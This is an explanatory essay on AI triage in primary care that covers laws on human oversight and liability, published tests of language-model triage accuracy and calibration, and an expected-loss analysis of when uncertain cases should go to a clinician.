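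The standards therefore require a named supervisor, and they can lead to stronger duties. For example, a practice might record as a hazard that the AI misses heart attacks without chest pain, and decide to refer everyone with jaw pain to a GP. It would then have to make sure the referral works. But the standards don't require a referral, and the practice could instead decide that an on-screen warning is enough.

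| Law or standard | Who must act | Human involvement required | Must a patient's case reach a clinician? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Provider, and the organisation using the system | Trained people who can override and stop the system | No, unless the provider's instructions require it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisation responsible for the decision | Human intervention in significant, solely automated decisions | Not necessarily: a human must intervene on request, but need not be a clinician |
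| Illinois therapy law | Therapists and companies offering therapy | A licensed professional conducts the therapy and approves AI recommendations | Yes, within therapy |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Manufacturer, and the organisation deploying the software | A clinical safety officer for the product and for its use | Only if the organisation adopts this as a safety measure |

None of these laws gives the woman a firm right to have a clinician look at her message before she receives advice.

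### Bills that would let AI triage alone

Some American campaigners think such a right would be a mistake. The Cicero Institute, a think tank, offers US states a model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), that would license companies to provide clinical services through AI. At the highest level of autonomy, a system could diagnose, treat, triage or prescribe without a human supervising each case. ALEC, which circulates model bills among state legislators, posted a nearly identical draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, which a member had submitted. ALEC had not adopted it as policy at that point, and neither text has legal force unless a state enacts it.

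The Cicero Institute's main argument is about access to care. Rural hospitals are closing and patients face dangerous waits, so it regards delay as a choice to let existing harms continue. It also expects people to use AI for medical problems whatever legislators do. If so, a licensed and insured service would be better for them than a consumer chatbot that no health regulator oversees.

The bill does contain safeguards. A company seeking a licence for autonomous services must appoint a physician as medical director, who oversees escalation procedures. The company first receives a provisional licence, normally for two years, during which the state can require physicians to confirm a set number of cases before it relaxes supervision. To get a full licence, the company must show that its system performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human in the same specialty. Companies must also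 report adverse events, including "inappropriate triage or failure to escalate care".

Up to this point the bill resembles the National Commission's plan for staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to L-plates for learner drivers. New models would begin under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation based on evidence from real use. But the bill would then let a successful system operate without case-by-case supervision, whereas the Commission's public engagement found that support for AI in health care depended on "meaningful human oversight".

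Several details of the bill would worry a safety reviewer. If the licensing official does not decide within 90 days of a complete application, or 120 days if it needs research ethics review, the company automatically gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days. The company only has to swear that it meets the minimum requirements. An autonomous service could therefore start treating patients because an official missed a deadline. New rules that materially restrict what licensed systems may do would need six votes on a nine-member advisory board and substantial evidence of a safety risk.

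The exemptions also fit triage poorly. Advisory AI, which suggests options and leaves the choice to the user, needs no licence if the patient's condition is non-critical, but triage has to find out whether it is. Under the bill, whether a condition counts as non-critical depends on the patient's presentation and the information reasonably available at the time. A program that told the woman "this sounds like indigestion, so you could try a pharmacy" might therefore be exempt, because her message makes the problem look minor.

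If the patient came to harm, investigators might struggle to work out why. The bill requires companies to keep a copy of each version of their system's logic for two years, but it exempts inaccessible components from outside suppliers and gives general-purpose language models as an example. In a service built on such a model, the exempt component could be the one that chose which questions to ask.

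The bill gives patients little help in reaching a human. Those using a supervised system can ask for a human review, "which may incur additional costs or time". Those using an autonomous system acknowledge that it has no routine human oversight and that they may go to a human provider instead, but that option is of little use in a county with no doctors.

### The argument for compulsory handover

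The case for requiring services to hand patients over to clinicians assumes that AI triage makes dangerous errors, that clinicians correct those errors, and that a clinician is available in time. If clinicians arrive too late or don't correct the errors, the duty costs money without making patients safer.

Few people would dispute that AI triage systems make errors, but it is much less certain that clinicians would correct them. A tired GP may approve whatever is on the screen, and a confident one may overrule a correct warning. Even if clinicians corrected most errors, a duty to review every triage decision could be a poor use of their time.

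System B, from the invented example earlier, triages 1,000 patients and rates 140 as emergencies. The other 860 include the five emergencies it missed. Suppose a GP spends three minutes reviewing each of these 860 cases and catches three of the five. The reviews take 43 hours, or more than 14 hours for each emergency caught. A GP could hold 84 ten-minute appointments in 14 hours, and some of those patients would be seriously ill too.

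The GP would need less time for each emergency caught if the practice could predict where the errors lie. If a referral rule picked out 100 of the 860 cases and four of the five missed emergencies were among them, the same GP would need five hours and would catch 2.4 emergencies on average, or about one every two hours. Both calculations assume the same three minutes per case and the same GP success rate, so the difference comes from how well the rule selects cases. A bad rule would leave cases like the woman's unread.

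How much extra work review creates also depends on what the practice did before. If GPs already read every request, continuing to do so adds no work, although the practice then saves less time by using AI. A service that has nobody to read the requests may have to close if review is compulsory.

Another objection is that if every recommendation had to wait for a clinician, so would the 95 emergencies that System B correctly identified. A duty can avoid this delay by letting advice to call an ambulance take effect at once and requiring a clinician's review only before the system tells a patient that their case can wait. This would send some people to hospital unnecessarily, 45 in the example, though a clinician could still ring them on the way. The woman would not be advised to visit a pharmacy until a GP had read her message. The advice on when to ring 999 matters most during that wait, since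 she may otherwise assume that hearing nothing means she is fine.

Defenders of autonomous triage can point out that humans get triage wrong too. A GP or a nurse might have taken the woman's word about her stomach. If clinicians working alone miss ten emergencies in 100 and a system misses five, replacing the system's judgement with theirs would make triage worse. But handover can combine the two judgements, and how many emergencies they miss together depends on whether they miss the same patients. A clinician who considers a heart attack when a patient mentions jaw pain adds a lot to a system that doesn't, but a second look won't help the woman if neither considers a heart attack without chest pain.

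Scarcity is the most serious of these objections, but it only partly supports the Cicero Institute's conclusion. An autonomous system that catches most emergencies may be an improvement for patients who would otherwise see nobody. But if the system decides that a patient needs a doctor today, a doctor still has to be available to treat them. A shortage of clinicians is therefore a good reason to choose carefully which cases they review, but a weaker reason to remove them from the cases most likely to go wrong. Where no clinician can respond in time, a service could still be required to give the more urgent advice in doubtful cases, although this would increase over-triage.

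Patients may also want a clinician involved for reasons other than accuracy. In the MHRA (2026) summary of responses to the Commission's call for evidence, patients and the public expected a human clinician to check clinical decisions involving AI, and industry respondents also supported keeping a human in the loop. A clinician can explain a decision to the patient and answer for it, which is a good reason to have somebody responsible but doesn't show that this person must read all 860 messages.

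### Who is responsible, and when

The call for evidence drew 761 responses between December 2025 and February 2026. Respondents disagreed about who should be liable if a professional follows a wrong answer from AI or wrongly overrides a correct one. Some chose the professional, others the healthcare provider or the manufacturer, and many wanted them to share liability.

Most respondents also saw shortcomings in existing liability law. Three-quarters of patients and members of the public called it unfit for AI, as did about half of healthcare professionals and providers. In the industry group, 62% thought it works in most cases but leaves gaps, and 14% considered it sufficient. These people and organisations chose to respond, so the percentages don't represent the public or the professions as a whole.

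The Commission proposed a shared-responsibility model, in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators have distinct duties. According to HTN, it recommended that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers set out the risk controls each side commits to, so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden once a product is in use. It also wanted the Department of Health and Social Care to bring healthcare organisations together to ensure patients can get redress for substandard care. The MHRA plans a working group on these responsibilities, with members including the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, and NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS. Burges Salmon expects a detailed implementation plan by spring 2027.

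For now, an injured patient in England has to rely on existing law. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is a legal statement on harm from AI that nobody intended. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published it on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Its central conclusion is that ordinary contract and negligence law can deal with most cases. The statement isn't binding, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects courts to consider it, according to the firm's summary, *AI and liability* (2026).

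The statement treats AI as having no legal personality. The woman can't sue the system, and no one is vicariously liable for it the way an employer is for an employee. Who she can sue depends partly on where her case was when things went wrong.

No clinician has seen the patient's case while she is answering the app's questions. The manufacturer may be liable if it designed the questions carelessly, and the practice if it chose or configured the product badly. Even without such carelessness, the practice may be liable if it owes a "non-delegable" duty, which means that it remains responsible for care even when others provide it. According to Mishcon de Reya, the statement concludes that an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable if AI causes the harm the organisation had to prevent, even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

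Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies this to NHS trusts, which run hospitals. It may also apply to general practices, because in *Hughes v Rattray* (2023) the Court of Appeal held that the owner of a dental practice owed a non-delegable duty to an NHS patient treated there by self-employed dentists.

Responsibility is easiest to lose while a case is waiting. Suppose the system refers the woman to a GP at 9.10 and the GP opens her message at 11.40. For those two and a half hours, neither the system nor a clinician is dealing with her case. The practice is the obvious party to hold responsible, and a Supreme Court case suggests how a patient might argue a claim. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have examined him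 within about 30 minutes. He went home after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage. The court held the trust liable for the misleading information, even though it came from a receptionist rather than a clinician.

An app's message that "a GP will look at this shortly" could mislead patients in the same way if nobody looks until the afternoon. The practice can reduce this risk by stating a realistic time and making a named clinician responsible for unopened cases. Its contract with the manufacturer can determine which of them eventually pays for a failure, but it cannot remove the woman's claim.

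Once the GP has opened the message, the GP's own conduct also matters. Clyde & Co considers that the *Bolam* test still applies, so a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion would support what they did. A GP who read the message, checked the record and reasonably judged the problem minor has a defence even if that judgement was wrong, but one who approved the rating without reading the message probably doesn't. The statement warns that professionals could also be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

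Several parties may have made mistakes, and the woman may be unable to prove that any one mistake was decisive. According to the statement, there is no reason in principle why courts could not use an established exception here. If several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, it may be enough to show that one party's breach made a material contribution. Her damages could fall if she was partly at fault, for example if she left out her diabetes when the app clearly asked about long-term conditions. If the app never asked, it would be hard to blame her.

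In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive will make claims against manufacturers easier. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. A patient must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but she doesn't have to prove negligence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once she has shown that it is likely. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes her by arguing that a GP should have caught the error, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the GP afterwards.

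The directive doesn't cover negligent care as such, so a claim about an unopened message would still depend on national law. It also doesn't apply to the practice in England. British product liability law dates from 1987, and it is doubtful whether software on its own counts as a product under it. The woman would probably have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, or bring her claim against the practice.

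## Where AI triage errs, and whether its confidence shows it

Under deferral, the triage system sends a GP the cases where its confidence is low. This protects patients only if its confidence tends to be low when it is wrong, and published tests suggest that its wrong answers often carry no sign of uncertainty.

### Three sources of uncertainty

Some uncertainty comes from missing facts. The woman with the aching jaw, for example, left out her diabetes. Her message doesn't mention breathlessness either, which could mean that she isn't breathless or that nobody asked. Asking her or checking her record would remove this uncertainty.

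Other cases stay uncertain even once all the facts are known, because experts disagree about them. Two GPs with the same facts about a patient's swollen calf may differ on whether she needs to go to hospital now or can wait until tomorrow. Asking her more questions won't settle that, so the service has to choose between two defensible answers.

A case can also be unlike anything in the system's training data. The patient may be taking a new drug with unfamiliar side effects, or a practice may be using a risk score developed from hospital records. The software will still produce an answer, so a person needs to recognise the mismatch.

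A single confidence figure combines different reasons for uncertainty, so a practice that sees "70% sure" can't tell whether to ask another question, accept either of two dispositions, or fetch a clinician.

Missing facts are a constant problem at first contact because patients don't know which details matter. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a 41-year-old woman who tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since yesterday. The tool doesn't ask how quickly the pain peaked, and she doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain.

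A paper arguing against autonomous triage cites a test of language models on 1,000 simulated headache consultations. With complete histories, a model recognised in 5.2% of cases that it could not yet decide. With only a fifth of the information, that figure rose to just 13.8%, and the models did not consider a wider range of diagnoses. The paper is not a systematic review, and several of its authors work at Atman Labs, an AI company. Still, a system that hesitates only slightly more often when most of the history is missing is unreliable at deciding when to defer.

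### A calibration example

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 patients a probability of needing emergency care, and 100 of them need it. The table uses invented numbers to compare a well-calibrated system with an overconfident one.

| Stated probability of an emergency | Patients | Emergencies, well-calibrated system | Emergencies, overconfident system |
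|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 24 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 60% | 60 | 36 | 30 |
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 26 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

With the overconfident system, 3% of the patients given a 1% risk of an emergency have one, and only 65% of those given a 90% risk do. A practice that checked only the total would miss this, because both systems predict 100 emergencies and 100 occur. To see the difference, the practice would have to find out what happened to hundreds of patients rated as low-risk.

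Good calibration is not enough to make a system useful. One that gave every patient a probability of 10% would be perfectly calibrated here but wouldn't distinguish emergencies from other cases. Even the well-calibrated system in the table leaves eight emergencies among the 800 patients it rates at 1%. That rating is exactly right for the group but doesn't identify which eight patients are the emergencies.

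Calibration also depends on what information the system has. Suppose 1% of all the people who type the woman's message are having a heart attack, but 10% of those who also have diabetes are. A system given only the message is perfectly calibrated if it estimates her risk at 1%, even though the diabetes in her medical record puts it at 10%. Checking the system's estimates against outcomes would not reveal this problem.

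### Signals and their blind spots

The simplest signal is stated confidence, a percentage that the developer has the model attach to its answer. A language model generates that percentage as text, so it may not match how often the answers are correct, and only testing can show whether it does. Sivanathan and colleagues cite one study in which leading models were systematically overconfident when revising clinical judgements, and another in which almost no model could flag a question that was unanswerable because information was missing.

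Developers can instead run the same case several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of doubt. This won't catch a mistake that the system makes every time. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put each of 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 twice in July 2026. ChatGPT-5.5 was the most consistent, giving the same advice in substance both times for 141 questions. But respiratory physicians judged 18 of its first answers unacceptable. Since only nine questions received inconsistent answers, at least half of those 18 were repeated in substance the second time.

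Comparing different models' answers should work better if the models make independent mistakes, but they may not, since developers train them on much the same kinds of text. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that six models agreed with one another about urgency more than with the correct answer, so agreement between two such models is weak evidence that either is right.

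Conformal prediction takes a more formal approach. It replaces the single answer with a set of dispositions that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%:

1. The developer runs the system on cases whose correct disposition is known, say 99 of them.
2. For each case, the developer records how far the system's probability for the correct disposition fell short of 1. If the system gave it 70%, the score is 0.30.
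3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, the set includes every disposition with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%.

If new patients come from the same population as the 99, the set will contain the right disposition at least 90% of the time on average. Suppose the system gives the woman a 60% probability for a pharmacy, 30% for a same-day appointment and 4% for the emergency department. Her set contains the pharmacy and the appointment, and the practice could refer her to a GP because the set has two options. But if the system gives the pharmacy 90%, her set contains only the pharmacy and she looks like an easy case.

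The 90% guarantee is an average over all patients. If one patient in ten has an emergency, a system could reach 90% by getting every emergency wrong and every other patient right. Developers can calculate a separate cut-off for emergencies if they have enough confirmed emergencies. The guarantee also fails when patients differ from those used to set the cut-off, so one calculated from hospital patients may not hold for an app's users.

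### The ChatGPT Health stress test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, began testing it two days later. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient relayed misleading reassurance or alarm.

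The tool had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct level. They accepted two neighbouring levels for half the vignettes, which the researchers called edge cases.

When only one triage level was correct, ChatGPT Health chose it in 35.2% of responses for non-urgent problems, 93.0% for problems that could wait weeks, 76.9% for urgent problems and 48.4% for emergencies. The 35% and 48% in the abstract are therefore the shares the tool got right, though they are easy to mistake for error rates because they appear next to the words "most dangerous failures". The tool over-triaged non-urgent problems in 64.8% of responses, though it never sent those patients to an emergency department, and under-triaged emergencies in 51.6%.

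That last figure comes from only four vignettes describing two patients, one with an asthma attack and the other with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. The tool under-triaged in 33 of 64 responses, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it under-triaged in none of 128 responses. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), reports that the tool under-triaged more than half of the emergencies but doesn't mention that there were only four vignettes. The study found a serious failure on one asthma case and a less frequent one on ketoacidosis, but two patients are too few to estimate a failure rate for emergencies in general.

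The asthma failures matter for deferral because they were so consistent that comparing repeated answers would have shown little disagreement. The tool chose the 24-to-48-hour level in 15 of 16 responses to the symptoms-only version and 13 of 16 to the version with test results. In one explanation, it identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, then played it down. A practice that looked only at the chosen level would have missed that warning.

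The researchers also had the tool rate its confidence in every answer. The article's main text doesn't compare those ratings with the errors, so readers can't tell from it whether the tool rated its confidence lower for the asthma patient than for the patients it triaged correctly.

Misleading reassurance, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, resembles what the woman with the aching jaw tells herself. The abstract reports an odds ratio of 11.7 for the effect of such reassurance in edge cases (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Recommendations changed four times as often with a misleading statement, in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) compared with 8 of 240 without one (3.3%). Those counts alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The larger figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes.

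Some of the statements minimised the patient's symptoms, while others were false alarms. Of the 40 changes in the tool's advice, 21 were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a misleading statement stayed within the range the physicians accepted. There was no significant effect in cases where only one level was correct. So the study shows that the tool's advice can change with what other people have told the patient, but not that reassurance usually makes it miss emergencies.

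Adding test results and other findings raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9% but did not reduce under-triage of emergencies, which went from 46.9% to 56.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, although their data can't rule out a sizeable difference between Black and white patients.

A separate safeguard, a banner with a suicide helpline number, appeared unpredictably, and for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For a 27-year-old who had a method in mind, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood test results, although the triage level stayed the same. Only one of the six vignettes in which the patient had identified a method triggered the banner. These results show that irrelevant details can switch it off,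 but 14 vignettes are too few to establish that it generally appears more often for lower-risk patients. A service that relied on the banner to identify patients for urgent transfer would miss some of those in most danger.

### How much the multiple-choice format explains

The Mount Sinai prompt made the tool pick a triage level even when it would normally have asked a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much such rules affected the result. They ran one version of each of the 60 vignettes on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, varying the wording of the case and the form of the answer.

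| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes | Acceptable answers on all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Multiple choice | 16.7% | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% | 78.7% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Multiple choice | 20.8% | 84.4% |

Multiple choice reduced measured under-triage here, but increased it in an earlier experiment in the same paper. On an asthma case that the team wrote with AI help, three models recommended emergency care every time in free text, but in at most 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter. Two other models recommended it every time in both formats. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, concluded that natural conversation improves triage, but the revised version withdraws this as a general claim.

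Many of the free-text "misses" were also less alarming than they sound. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically advised the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. Two language models then assigned this advice to one of the four levels, often 24 to 48 hours. About 60% of all the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. Such advice is sensible when a fact is missing, but it earns no credit in a test that allows only one reply.

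The team's clinician also doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed to go to the emergency department. If the clinician is right, most of the 33 failures reflect a disagreement between experts. But this was one clinician's view. The three Mount Sinai physicians set their levels independently from published guidelines and agreed closely (kappa 0.90 across the vignettes). Ramaswamy and colleagues maintain that no experienced clinician would delay treating these patients.

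The replication did not include ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in the team's region, or the 16 conditions. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of four emergency vignettes in the versions the team used. That result is fairer to compare with the 16.7% than the published 51.6% is, but the sample is very small.

In a May 2026 follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues examined the internal workings of three small models. They gave each model the same 60 cases in patient-style wording, with and without a multiple-choice instruction at the end. The smallest model was less accurate with multiple choice (55.0%) than in free text (71.7%). A larger model from the same family was more accurate with multiple choice (81.7%) than in free text (71.7%). The third model also scored higher with multiple choice, but the difference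 could easily be chance.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict, from each model's internal activity, whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. While the models were processing the case, the classifier's area under the curve was between 0.95 and 1.00 in both formats. Just before the multiple-choice answer, it fell to between 0.53 and 0.87. A model can therefore hold information about urgency that has partly faded by the time it answers. In principle, a developer could monitor the internal activity for signs of urgency that are missing from the answer the patient sees.

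This doesn't fully explain the format's effect, because the classifier's performance fell about as much before free-text answers. The findings are also correlations from 60 cases and three small models. When the researchers altered internal features linked to the format in the smallest model, at most two of its 60 answers changed. Both papers give good reason to distrust a single headline rate, but neither shows that ChatGPT Health would have sent the asthma patient to hospital if it could have answered freely.

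Xiao and colleagues' test avoids some of these problems. It used free text, physicians judged the answers, and 50 of the questions described patients who needed emergency help immediately. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of the 50, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. However, the researchers had removed 12 questions with too little information and 10 for which they couldn't settle on a stable reference answer. The results therefore leave out much of the uncertainty a triage service faces.

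### Deciding before the evidence is in

If missing facts cause errors, a system could keep asking questions until it knows enough, but it would have to recognise when it does. In a September 2026 study, Srirag and colleagues tested this with conversations between emergency nurses and patients, which language models had generated from real hospital records. After each of five stages, a model could assign an urgency level from 1 to 5 or wait for more of the conversation. Three clinicians did the same for 50 of the conversations.

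After the opening exchange, most models usually chose a triage level a quarter or half of the way through the rest of the conversation, while the clinicians tended to wait longer. The clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94 for agreement with the correct level, and the best model scored 0.295, on a form of kappa that penalises large errors most. The clinicians' scores show that the conversations contained enough information to choose the right level.

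Waiting longer wouldn't have solved the problem. When the models had to give an urgency level at every stage, their agreement with the correct answer barely improved after the first four turns, in which the patient says what is wrong. Removing those turns changed the results, but removing later ones made almost no difference. In the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability given to the correct level fell as the conversation went on, typically by a factor of between two and six. Yet two of the models, when asked to list red flags from the later turns, listed more in the most urgent cases. These two could find the relevant facts but didn't use them properly to judge urgency.

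Taking a majority vote over five repeated answers didn't help, and turning on extended reasoning helped only one of the six models slightly. Real patients might behave differently from simulated ones, and a nurse asked the questions here, so the study doesn't measure how well a model would question patients. The result is still worrying for the woman with the aching jaw, because a system that settles on her stomach complaint could leave its rating unchanged even after she answers "yes" to a question about diabetes.

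### Messages from the public

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, had six language models sort 300 messages that people had sent to an online medical service into self-care, a routine appointment, urgent review by a clinician, or emergency care. They then paired the better models and simulated a service that accepts an answer when both models agree and defers to a human when they disagree.

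The pairs of models agreed on 57% to 68% of the messages, and the shared answer was right only 54% to 60% of the time. Agreement on self-care was fairly reliable, but when both models chose urgent review, they were right in only about a quarter of cases. Many of these errors were presumably over-triage, since almost half the messages needed only self-care. Still, agreement between models can be a poor sign of accuracy for cases of intermediate urgency.

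In their May 2026 paper, Zhou and Li recommend sending disputed and ambiguous messages to humans, along with everything that the models label urgent or an emergency. When the models agree on self-care, a service might accept the answer automatically if it audits such answers. This policy makes sense given the results, but if both models attributed the woman's symptoms to a stomach upset, nobody would read her message unless the audit happened to include it.

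The evidence behind the policy is also limited. Two researchers, not clinicians, finalised the correct labels, and the models were small or inexpensive ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The four best-performing models never rated an emergency as suitable for self-care or a routine appointment, but there were only 26 emergencies, so the true rate of such errors could still be about one in ten.

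All these tests gave the models a finished message or conversation. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ with 1,298 members of the public. Sivanathan and colleagues report that the models in this study identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given curated descriptions, but in fewer than 34.5% when people described the problem in conversation. They also report that participants with AI help did no better than those without it.

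OpenAI, Meta and Cohere released those three models in the spring of 2024, nearly two years before the study appeared in February 2026, so the figures shouldn't be read as estimates for current models. They also measure how often the condition was named, not how well people chose how urgently to seek care. Models probably still do worse in conversation than on curated cases, though, because part of the gap comes from what people leave out. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the models often mentioned the right condition during the conversation but failed to draw out a missing detail or keep the condition in the final decision.

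### The confident error

Suppose a system attributes the woman's symptoms to a stomach upset and estimates a 1% chance that she needs emergency care. Repeated runs and a second model give the same answer, and her conformal set contains only the pharmacy. None of these checks would send her to a GP, because they all rely on the same message, which doesn't mention her diabetes.

A stricter confidence threshold wouldn't solve this. If a practice refers everyone whom the well-calibrated system in the table rates at 20% or more, clinicians see 200 patients, including 92 of the 100 emergencies. With the overconfident system, they also see 200 patients, but only 76 of the emergencies. The practice can weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary reviews and choose a different threshold, but the other 24 emergencies have the same 1% rating as hundreds of people with minor problems. To include them,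 the practice would have to set the threshold so low that it referred all 1,000 patients.

Finding her therefore requires a check that doesn't depend on the system's confidence, such as her medical record or a fixed rule about jaw pain in people over 50. A practice can also have a GP read a random sample of the cases that the system rates as safe. If the GP reads 100 of the 800, the sample will contain on average one missed emergency with the well-calibrated system and three with the overconfident one. Over several months, the practice could estimate how many emergencies it is missing, but seven out of eight of the missed patients would not be in the sample.

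## When uncertainty should trigger escalation

Even with a perfectly calibrated probability, the right choice for a practice depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If a triage system estimates a 5% chance that the woman with the aching jaw has an emergency, the practice can advise self-care, send her to hospital or have a GP read her message. One way to choose is to score how bad each mistake would be and pick the option with the lowest expected loss, which is the average score over many patients with the same risk.

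### The cost of each option

In this invented example, a patient has an emergency with probability p. Missing an emergency is a loss of 100 units, and sending someone to hospital needlessly is a loss of 5. Self-care advice does harm only if the patient has an emergency, so its expected loss is 100p. Emergency referral is wasteful only if she doesn't, so its expected loss is 5(1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 4.8%. If these are the only two options, the practice should refer every patient whose chance of an emergency is higher than that.

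Now suppose a GP can review the case. The review takes 1 unit of the GP's time, and the GP misses 10% of emergencies and needlessly refers 10% of the other patients. The expected cost has three parts:

- the GP's time: 1
- emergencies the GP misses: 0.1 × 100p = 10p
- needless referrals by the GP: 0.1 × 5(1 − p) = 0.5 − 0.5p

These add up to 1.5 + 9.5p. Review has a lower total than self-care when p is above about 1.7%, and a lower total than emergency referral when p is below about 24%.

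This assumes that the GP reads the message immediately. If the patient has to wait and could get worse, the delay might add 10p to the expected loss from review, raising it to 1.5 + 19.5p. Review is then best when p is between about 1.9% and 14%.

| Chance of an emergency | Self-care | Immediate review | Review after a wait | Emergency referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
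| 5% | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 60.0 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 2.0 |

Waiting for review barely changes the lower limit, because few patients near it have an emergency, but it cuts the upper limit by about 40%. For a patient with a 60% risk of an emergency, joining the review queue carries more than six times the expected loss of going to hospital. Even an immediate review would be worse for her than going to hospital, since the GP wrongly reassures one emergency patient in ten. Patients who are likely to have an emergency should therefore go straight to emergency care.

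All these limits depend on the invented figures. If a missed emergency counted for 1,000 units instead of 100, immediate review would be best between about 0.2% and 3.3%. Any cut-off in a triage product implies a ratio between such figures, even if the manufacturer never wrote it down, and a practice should ask what it is.

Doctors have reasoned this way about tests for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a suspected disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between them. In triage, the GP's review takes the place of the test.

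Their model uses fixed error rates for the test, as the example above uses a fixed 10% for the GP. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, argues that fixing these rates leads doctors to test too little when the result is a matter of degree, because the best way to interpret such a result depends on the patient's prior risk. A GP's judgement is also a matter of degree, and a GP who knows that a patient's risk is 20% can refer her on weaker evidence. The range for review may therefore be somewhat wider than the example suggests.

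### When the stated risk is wrong

Suppose the woman's true risk is 5% but the system reports 1%. The practice advises self-care, with an expected loss of 5, when a review would have had an expected loss of about 2. If her true risk is 1% but the system reports 5%, the practice arranges an unnecessary review, with an expected loss of 1.6 instead of 1. Understating the risk here adds about five times as much expected loss as overstating it (about 3 versus 0.6), so a practice that doubts its system's calibration has a reason to start reviewing patients at reported risks below 1.7%.

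Calibration matters most around the cut-offs, because errors that don't change the advice do no harm. The overconfident system in the earlier calibration example assigned a 90% risk to patients whose true risk was 65%, but they belong in hospital either way. It also assigned a 1% risk to 800 patients whose true risk was 3%. Those patients should have had a review, and advising self-care instead adds about 970 units of cost for every 1,000 patients triaged.

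### Asking another question first

Two patients can both have a 5% risk of an emergency for different reasons. One has answered every relevant question, and about one in 20 people with her answers has an emergency. The other hasn't said whether she is breathless. Suppose that one in ten patients like her is breathless and has a 41% risk, while the rest have a 1% risk. Her overall risk is also 5%, but asking her whether she is breathless would show whether to use 41% or 1% instead.

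The option with the lowest loss is emergency referral (2.95) if she is breathless and self-care (1) if she isn't. The average loss after asking her is about 1.2, compared with 2 for an immediate review, so the question is worth asking if the time and delay add less than 0.8. For the patient who has already answered everything, more questions would only postpone the review.

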